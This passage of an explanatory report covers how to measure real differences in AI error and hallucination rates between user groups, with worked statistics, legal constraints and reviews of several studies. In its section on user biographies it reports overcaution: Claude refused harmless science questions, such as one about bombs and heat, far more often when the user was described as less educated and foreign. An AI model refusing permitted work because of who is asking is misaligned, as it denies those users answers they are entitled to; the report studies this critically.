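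Bias arises when survey respondents differ from the rest of their group. Say that half of group B writes standard English and gets errors in 5% of answers, while the other half writes in a dialect and gets errors in 15%. If 18% of the standard-English writers and 2% of the dialect writers answer the survey, group B's measured error rate is 6% instead of 10%, and its gap with a group whose error rate is 5% falls from 5 points to 1.

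The operator can partly check for this, without collecting new data, by calculating the error rate among users who didn't answer. In the example, it is 6.5%. If the respondents were typical, this figure would lie between the two groups' measured rates of 5% and 6%, so they can't be typical. A figure within that range wouldn't prove that they were.

### What an audit should disclose

Missing group labels also affect attempts to make a model fairer. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that choose between five ways of training or adjusting a model. The models predicted outcomes such as income and employment, using US census surveys of all 50 states from 2018 to 2022. Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels at random. In other runs, the largest race-and-sex group kept its labels four times as often as the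 rest. Each audit ran with five random seeds, which also changed the rows it sampled.

Several results looked alarming until Tomar compared them with a suitable baseline. Three concern threshold optimisation, which sets a different cut-off for each group to even out error rates.

| Result | At first | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding labels changed the recommended method | 37.3% | Rerunning with all labels changed it in 53.8% |
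| The same, with every label hidden | 60.2% | 43.7% when identical models count as one |
| Threshold optimisation narrowed a race or sex gap but made things worse for a combination of the two | 94.2% | 61.7% among models accurate enough to recommend; 55.0% in reruns of the ordinary model |
| Accuracy lost by the hardest-hit group under threshold optimisation, beyond the average loss | 7.6 points | 5.6 points in reruns |
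| Threshold optimisation changed which group was worst off | 73.4% | 58.4% in reruns |

The first result reverses, because hiding labels changed the recommendation less often than rerunning the audit did. The second came largely from how the software breaks ties. Without labels, three of the methods produced the same model, and the software chose between them by alphabetical order of their names. Only the last result clearly remains, at 15 points above its baseline. Threshold optimisation did do harm, but the harm was widespread and lowered accuracy for the whole population by 13.3 points.

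Tomar hid labels only when training and adjusting the models, and used the complete labels to calculate every gap. A real operator would also be missing labels when calculating the gap, so the study doesn't show that missing labels are harmless for measuring it.

Tomar recommends nine disclosures. Three describe what the audit compared: the candidate methods, the rule for choosing between them, and any that gave identical predictions. Another three cover how much the results vary between reruns, how many labels were available, and whether some groups lost more labels than others. The last three cover gaps for combinations such as race and sex, the accuracy for the worst-off group, and how often the identity of that group changes. New York City already requires some of this, since published bias audits of hiring software there must give the number of people whose demographic category is unknown.

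### What the law allows

EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religious belief and health. Sex and education are outside these categories, though ordinary data protection rules still apply to them. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for detecting bias, but only for providers of "high-risk" systems, which usually don't include general chat assistants.

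The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a, which also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. For these other systems and models, processing special-category data must be strictly necessary to detect or correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. More frequent errors in medical answers to one ethnic group could plausibly qualify, but it is less clear that more frequent errors about film trivia would.

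Six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
- The operator limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date privacy protections, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The operator deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
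- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The first condition may require an operator to explain why a test with invented names isn't enough. One good reason is that swapping names can't detect gaps caused by how real users write. The fourth could complicate having an outside vendor hold the data, if a contractor counts as another party. Guessing ethnicity from names probably doesn't avoid these rules, since the guess is itself information about someone's ethnicity. The National Law Review reported that Europe's data protection authorities asked lawmakers in January 2026 to keep such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited. Article 4a permits these checks for general assistants but doesn't require them.

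In the United States, the restrictions on lenders depend on the type of transaction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars creditors from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, though creditors may invite people to state their group voluntarily for compliance checks. However, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* explains that mortgage lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act generally have to collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. A bank whose assistant handles both mortgages and car loans might therefore have to record race for mortgages and avoid asking about it for car loans. The credit rule doesn't apply to a general chatbot.

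US lenders also have less legal reason to look for gaps than they did. A final rule from the CFPB, effective from 21 July 2026, changed its provisions on disparate impact, which is harm to one group from a policy that appears neutral. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains that the regulator no longer thinks the federal law on equal access to credit authorises liability for disparate impact. An unintended difference in error rates is the kind of harm this liability covered.

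## When is a difference in error rates between groups real?

An operator that knows every user's group can still measure a gap in error rates that isn't real. The gap may come from chance, a judge that makes more mistakes on one group's answers, differences in what the groups ask, or a shortage of sources for checking one group's answers.

### Chance

Suppose the invented assistant makes errors in 6% of its answers to group A and 8% of its answers to group B. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the operator has to check

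$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.06\times 0.94+0.08\times 0.92)}{(0.08-0.06)^2} \approx 2{,}550$$

answers in each group. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. If group B receives a fifth of all answers, a simple random sample needs about 8,600 answers in total to reach the same power. Drawing equal numbers from each group takes about 5,100.

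If the true gap is 2 points and each group has 1,000 answers, the test has only about 42% power. The measured gap must reach about 2.2 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true gap. An operator that follows up only the significant gaps will tend to overestimate them.

The problem gets worse with many groups. Suppose an operator compares 20 languages, all with a true error rate of 6%, and checks 100 answers in each. On average, the lowest measured rate will be about 2% and the highest about 11%. The operator would report a gap of nearly 9 points even though the true rates are equal.

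Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that all the common ways of summarising differences between many groups have this upward bias, including the largest gap, the largest ratio and the average distance from the mean. They recommend the variance because its bias is easy to calculate and remove. If $Y_k$ is the measured rate in group $k$, $n_k$ is the number of answers checked there and $K$ is the number of groups, the corrected variance is

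$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k-\bar Y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{Y_k(1-Y_k)}{n_k}.$$

The first term is the variance of the measured rates, and the second is the variance expected from sampling error. In the example, both are about 0.00056, so their difference is close to zero. If the true rates instead had a standard deviation of 2 points, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, and the correction would bring it back to about 2.

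The margin of error needs its own correction. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate it, resamples the data many times and recalculates the result each time. Resampling adds a second round of sampling error, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice the single correction from each recalculated variance. In their simulation of 100 groups with the same true accuracy and about 50 observations each, more than 99% of the 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero with the double correction, while none did with a single correction or no correction.

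They also trained a model to predict high incomes from US census data. Without the correction, the share of high earners the model recognised seemed to differ significantly by race and by age. With the double correction, the intervals for both differences included zero. Some groups were very small, and the oldest age group had only about 15 people.

The corrected variance can be near zero even when one group gets worse answers than the rest. If one of the 20 languages had an error rate of 12% and the others 6%, the true variance would be 0.00018, which is about as much as chance alone typically moves the estimate, so the operator would often miss the difference. A better test for a single group whose error rate looks high is to check a fresh sample of its answers, because the new sample didn't influence the choice of group.

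### Audits that choose their queries

An outside auditor may not be able to run thousands of queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by choosing each batch of queries according to the results so far. The method trains small language models to reproduce the scores that the audited system has already given, with one version making the gap between groups as large as possible and the other making it as small as possible. It then queries the system with the texts on which the two versions disagree most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are close enough.

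The researchers tested their method on a classifier of toxic comments and on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to identify people's occupations from biographies. They measured the gap between groups in AUC, the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. To estimate the gap to within 0.02, their method needed 144 queries for the comments and 340 for the biographies, while stratified sampling needed 5,956 and 1,748.

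The larger saving came from a classifier deliberately trained to be biased, with a gap of about 0.14. The gap for GPT-4.1-mini was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. With a looser limit of 0.05, the saving on the biographies shrank to 148 queries against 212.

The method also assumes the auditor already has the correct label and group for every text. In a hallucination audit, checking an answer takes much more work than asking the question. The experiments therefore don't show how much work the method would save an auditor of a chat assistant.

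### Unequal judging

A judge can create a gap by making more mistakes on one group's answers. Suppose both groups have a true error rate of 6% and the judge catches 80% of the errors in each. Its specificity is 95% for group A but 90% for group B, perhaps because it misreads group B's dialect. The apparent rates are

$$p_A = 0.80\times 0.06+0.05\times 0.94 = 9.5\%$$

$$p_B = 0.80\times 0.06+0.10\times 0.94 = 14.2\%.$$

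With 10,000 judged answers per group, the operator would report a gap of 4.7 points, plus or minus 0.9.

Correcting both rates with the same calibration set makes things worse, as it did in Fiedler's comparison of two models. If half the set comes from each group, the judge's specificity appears to be 92.5%. The correction for the judge's mistakes then gives 2.8% for group A and 9.2% for group B, which widens the false gap to 6.5 points. Calibrating within each group gives the right answer:

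$$\frac{0.095-0.05}{0.75}=6\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.142-0.10}{0.70}=6\%.$$

Determining whether a gap is real takes many human labels. With 200 sound and 200 hallucinated answers in each group's calibration set, the corrected gap is zero, plus or minus about 6.9 points. Having people check 400 random answers from each group, without using the judge, would give a margin of 3.3 points.

Unequal judging can also hide a real gap. Suppose the true error rates are 6% for group A and 10% for group B, and specificity is 95% for both, but the judge catches 80% of group A's errors and only 40% of group B's. The apparent error rates are 9.5% and 8.5%, so group B seems to get slightly better answers.

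### Different questions

Suppose the judge is perfect and the assistant makes errors on 2% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, regardless of who asks. Hard questions make up 10% of group A's traffic and 40% of group B's. Group A's error rate is $0.9\times 2\%+0.1\times 20\% = 3.8\%$, and group B's is $0.6\times 2\%+0.4\times 20\% = 9.2\%$.

Standardisation removes the effect of the mix by giving both groups the same one. If $E_{g,s}$ is group $g$'s error rate on questions of type $s$, and $w_s$ is that type's share in the chosen standard mix, the standardised rate is

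$$E_g^{\text{std}} = \sum_s w_s\,E_{g,s}.$$

If group A receives 80% of all answers, hard questions are 16% of the total. With that mix, both groups have a standardised rate of 4.9%, so the gap is zero.

When the gap varies by type of question, the standardised gap depends on which group's mix of questions is used. If group B's error rate on hard questions were 25%, the standardised gap would be 0.5 points with group A's mix and 2 points with group B's. The raw gap would be 7.4 points, of which 5.4 come from group B asking more hard questions and 2 from its higher error rate on them. Operators also need to define the types by what users ask, because defining "hard" by whether the model got the answer wrong would remove any standardised gap, including a real one.

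A group can even have a higher overall error rate than another group but a lower rate on every type of question, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If group B's error rates were 1.5% on easy questions and 18% on hard ones, both would be lower than group A's, yet group B's overall rate would be 8.1% against group A's 3.8%.

An unrepresentative set of questions can mislead an auditor in the same way. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) divided a collection of online comments among 20 simulated auditors. Each measured the difference between two groups in how often a model flagged comments as toxic. When the auditors had similar sets of comments, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14. When the sets differed greatly, the estimates spanned 1.81, on a scale from −1 to 1, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. Adding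 up all the auditors' counts before calculating the rates recovered the overall gap exactly, while averaging their separate gaps did not. But this is still a raw gap, so a difference in what the two groups write could explain it.

The case for reporting the raw gap is that it describes what happens to people. Group B gets 92 wrong answers per thousand and group A gets 38. Someone in group B who acts on a wrong answer is no better off if someone in group A would have received the same one. An operator that publishes only the adjusted gap could also keep adjusting for more categories until the difference disappears.

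The argument for the adjusted gap is that the raw gap can reward bad service. If an assistant refused every hard question, its error rate would be 2% in both groups and the raw gap would vanish, but 40% of group B's questions would go unanswered, compared with 10% of group A's. The raw gap also gives an operator a reason to avoid attracting users with hard questions, even if no other assistant answers those questions better.

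The raw gap is better for judging whether one group gets more errors, and so whether there is a problem, while the adjusted gap is better for deciding what to fix. If the adjusted gap is zero, retraining the model to ignore cues about who is asking won't help group B, but improving its answers to hard questions will. Readers can calculate both gaps if the report publishes each group's error rate on every type of question and the share of that group's traffic each type makes up.

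### Unequal reference material

Some languages have fewer sources, so a checker can settle fewer claims in them. Suppose 6% of claims are false in both language A and language B. The checker can settle 95% of claims in language A and 75% in language B, and the unsettled claims are false as often as the others. The measured error rates then depend on how the operator counts the unsettled claims.

| Undecidable claims | Language A | Language B |
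|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 10.7% | 29.5% |
| Left out | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Count as correct | 5.7% | 4.5% |

Speakers of language B seem to get far worse answers under one rule and slightly better ones under another. If 20% of the undecidable claims in each language were false, the true error rates would be 6.7% and 9.5%. Leaving those claims out would then hide a gap of 2.8 percentage points.

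*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) extended FActScore to biographies in 19 languages and found that hallucination rates varied, especially between languages with much and little written material. The scoring method may have contributed to these differences. FActScore counts claims missing from its source as unsupported, so the same biography will score worse in a language with a shorter Wikipedia page.

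An operator can reduce the problem by letting the checker use sources in any language and by publishing the share of undecidable claims for each group. It can also ask the same questions in every language and check them all against one reference. But using the same questions favours subjects that are well documented somewhere, and a village's bus timetable, for example, may be available only in the local language.

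### What three studies exclude

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared invented text in transcripts of people with and without a speech impairment. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimated hallucination rates in 30 languages. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) asked models the same questions while varying the description of the user. The table shows how far each design rules out the four false explanations.

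| Study | Chance | Unequal judging | Different questions | Unequal references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Partly | Partly | Largely | Yes |
| 30 languages | Largely | Partly | No | Largely |
| User descriptions | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Invented text in transcripts

Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to speak. Koenecke and colleagues split recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each. They ran the segments through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, once in April 2023 and again in May. They used software to find segments where the two Whisper transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, then reviewed those segments by hand. In one case, a speaker retelling Cinderella broke off in mid-sentence, and Whisper added "Thank you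 for watching!"

Ungrounded text, meaning text that nobody said in the recording, appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group ($p = 0.019$). A simple test gives about this $p$-value if every segment is independent, but there were about 30 segments per person. If errors in one person's segments had a correlation of just 0.02, the $p$-value would rise to about 0.055. The evidence against chance is therefore weaker than the original $p$-value suggests.

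The interviews used standard tasks, such as describing a picture, so the groups spoke about similar things. The gap also remained, at 1.8% against 1.2%, when the researchers matched speakers on characteristics such as age, gender, race and education. Both groups had human transcripts for reference. But the search missed any hallucination that was the same in both runs, and these could be more common in one group.

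Pauses explain part of the difference. Segments from speakers with aphasia were on average 41% non-speech, compared with 15% in the control group, and invented text was more likely in segments with a higher share of non-speech. As with dialect, adjusting for pauses would hide part of the harm, because long pauses are a common symptom of aphasia.

These results are out of date. When the researchers retested the 187 affected segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, 9 of them from speakers with aphasia. This 94% drop isn't a reliable measure of improvement, because the researchers had selected the segments for earlier failures, which often varied from run to run. The selection also favours the competing services from Google, Amazon and others, which invented nothing on these segments.

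*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, used transcripts from October 2023. It found 56 segments with invented text, all from Whisper, and 53 of them came from speakers with aphasia. Invented text appeared in 1.2% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 0.2% of segments from the control group. The analysis accounted for several segments coming from the same speaker, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference.

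Unequal judging is a more likely explanation. Mei and colleagues reviewed only 1,198 files, all with extreme scores on measures of transcription error, and speakers with aphasia have worse scores on average. Their segments were also shorter, typically 27 words compared with 100 for the control group. Ten invented words therefore lengthen a typical segment by 37% for a speaker with aphasia but by only 10% for a control speaker, so they are less likely to trigger a review in the control group. When the researchers added noise or silence to a smaller set of recordings, or cut them short, the two groups' hallucination counts were much closer, at 85 and 65, and no single change produced a significant difference between the groups.

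In the same study, the choice of reference transcript affected the gap in ordinary transcription errors. Whisper's word error rate was 57% for speakers with aphasia and 32% for the control group when the reference included every "um" and repetition. Removing these from the transcripts lowered the rates to 23% and 10%, which roughly halved the gap in percentage points. All six people with aphasia who stated a preference chose the cleaned version.

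A later version of Whisper still invented text when nobody was speaking. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that Whisper large-v3 did so on 87% of recordings without speech, and that adjusting its internal calculations reduced this to 27%. Neither figure measures how often the model invents text when a speaker pauses, since these recordings had no speech. On the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, produced no harmful inventions, though it repeated text on 10 of them.

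### Hallucination across 30 languages

ul Islam and colleagues had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles in 30 languages, and 11 fairly small open models answered them. A detector then compared each answer with its article and marked the hallucinated tokens, the short fragments of text that models process. The study therefore measures ungrounded text per token, not per answer.

The researchers corrected each language's rate for the detector's mistakes. If the detector marks $H$ of $N$ tokens, and its precision and recall (sensitivity) in that language are $P$ and $R$, the estimated rate is

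$$\frac{P \times H}{R \times N}.$$

The models' average hallucination rates were between 7% and 12%. Among languages, Sindhi had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew the highest, at 16.8%. The rate did not correlate with how much text exists in a language. Sindhi's Wikipedia, for example, has only about 18,000 articles. Answers were longer in languages with more text, so they contained more hallucinated tokens in total.

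The researchers limited the effect of thin sources by using only articles of at least 2,000 characters with a history of collaborative editing, and by requiring each article to contain the answer. They checked 50 questions in each of five languages and found that the article contained the answer in 98% of cases. But these filters also removed the poorly documented subjects on which speakers of smaller languages might get the worst answers. The questions also differed between languages, because the articles came from each language's own Wikipedia.

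The correction for unequal judging has two weaknesses. People labelled test data in only five languages, all widely used. For the other 25, the precision and recall came from errors that GPT-4 inserted on purpose. In the five languages, the two kinds of labels gave hallucination rates that correlated at 0.83, but both sets of rates used the same detections, so some of that agreement was automatic.

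Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly marks 5% of sound ones, and 30% of the tokens in the test data are hallucinated. The formula multiplies every detected rate by about 1.09. It would estimate true rates of 6% and 10% in two languages as 10.4% and 13.6%, so the second language's rate would appear 32% higher than the first's when it is really 67% higher. A real relationship with the amount of text could therefore appear weaker than it is. With only 30 languages, chance could also hide a moderate relationship.

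By contrast, the more recent *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found consistently higher hallucination rates in the languages with less text, particularly Icelandic. For the smallest model, up to 60% of answers contained a hallucination. Counting by answer probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because it should raise the rates for languages with longer answers, which ul Islam and colleagues found were the languages with more text. But both studies relied on detectors trained on artificial errors, and a detector that is worse at Icelandic could create or enlarge the gap. Human labels in several smaller languages would help settle the question.

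### Users described as less educated or less fluent

Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed a short biography of an imagined user before each multiple-choice question and recorded whether the model chose the right answer. They used the same questions and answer key for every user, so unequal judging, different questions and unequal references cannot explain a difference in accuracy between users. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 1,000 school science questions.

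| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy was 25.5 points lower with the less educated Iranian's biography than with the more educated Iranian's, far more than chance variation between questions could explain. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed. Llama did worse with any biography than with none, and worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. Comparing only the less educated American with the version without a biography would therefore have wrongly suggested a bias against less educated Americans.

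The wording of the biography also matters. In a separate experiment, Claude scored about 80% with two other biographies of less educated Iranians, 10 points higher than in the table. The significance tests compare scores for particular biographies and don't account for this variation. A study of how models treat a group would need many biographies for each kind of user, just as a survey needs many people.

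A refusal also counts as a failure here. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from users described as less educated and foreign, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given. It declined to tell a Russian villager which bombs release more of their energy as heat, but answered correctly without the biography. Some of the accuracy gap therefore comes from refusals rather than wrong answers, and refusals need a different remedy. *Who's Asking?* (2025) describes similar behaviour, including refusals of harmless questions because the user had claimed to be a skilled safecracker.

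The 2024 study's figures describe models that are now out of date. The study also acknowledges that its biographies, some written in exaggerated broken English, may overstate the effect. Few users introduce themselves this way, though a memory feature can give a model similar details.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) changes the English in real requests for writing help instead of using invented biographies. The researchers created 190,911 versions and gave them to 34 open models. The models didn't copy misspellings into their replies, but their vocabulary and style reflected those of the request. The least fluent requests received substantially worse replies than the most fluent ones. The study concerns writing quality, so it doesn't show whether less fluent users also receive more false claims. Making the same changes to factual questions with known answers would test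 that directly.
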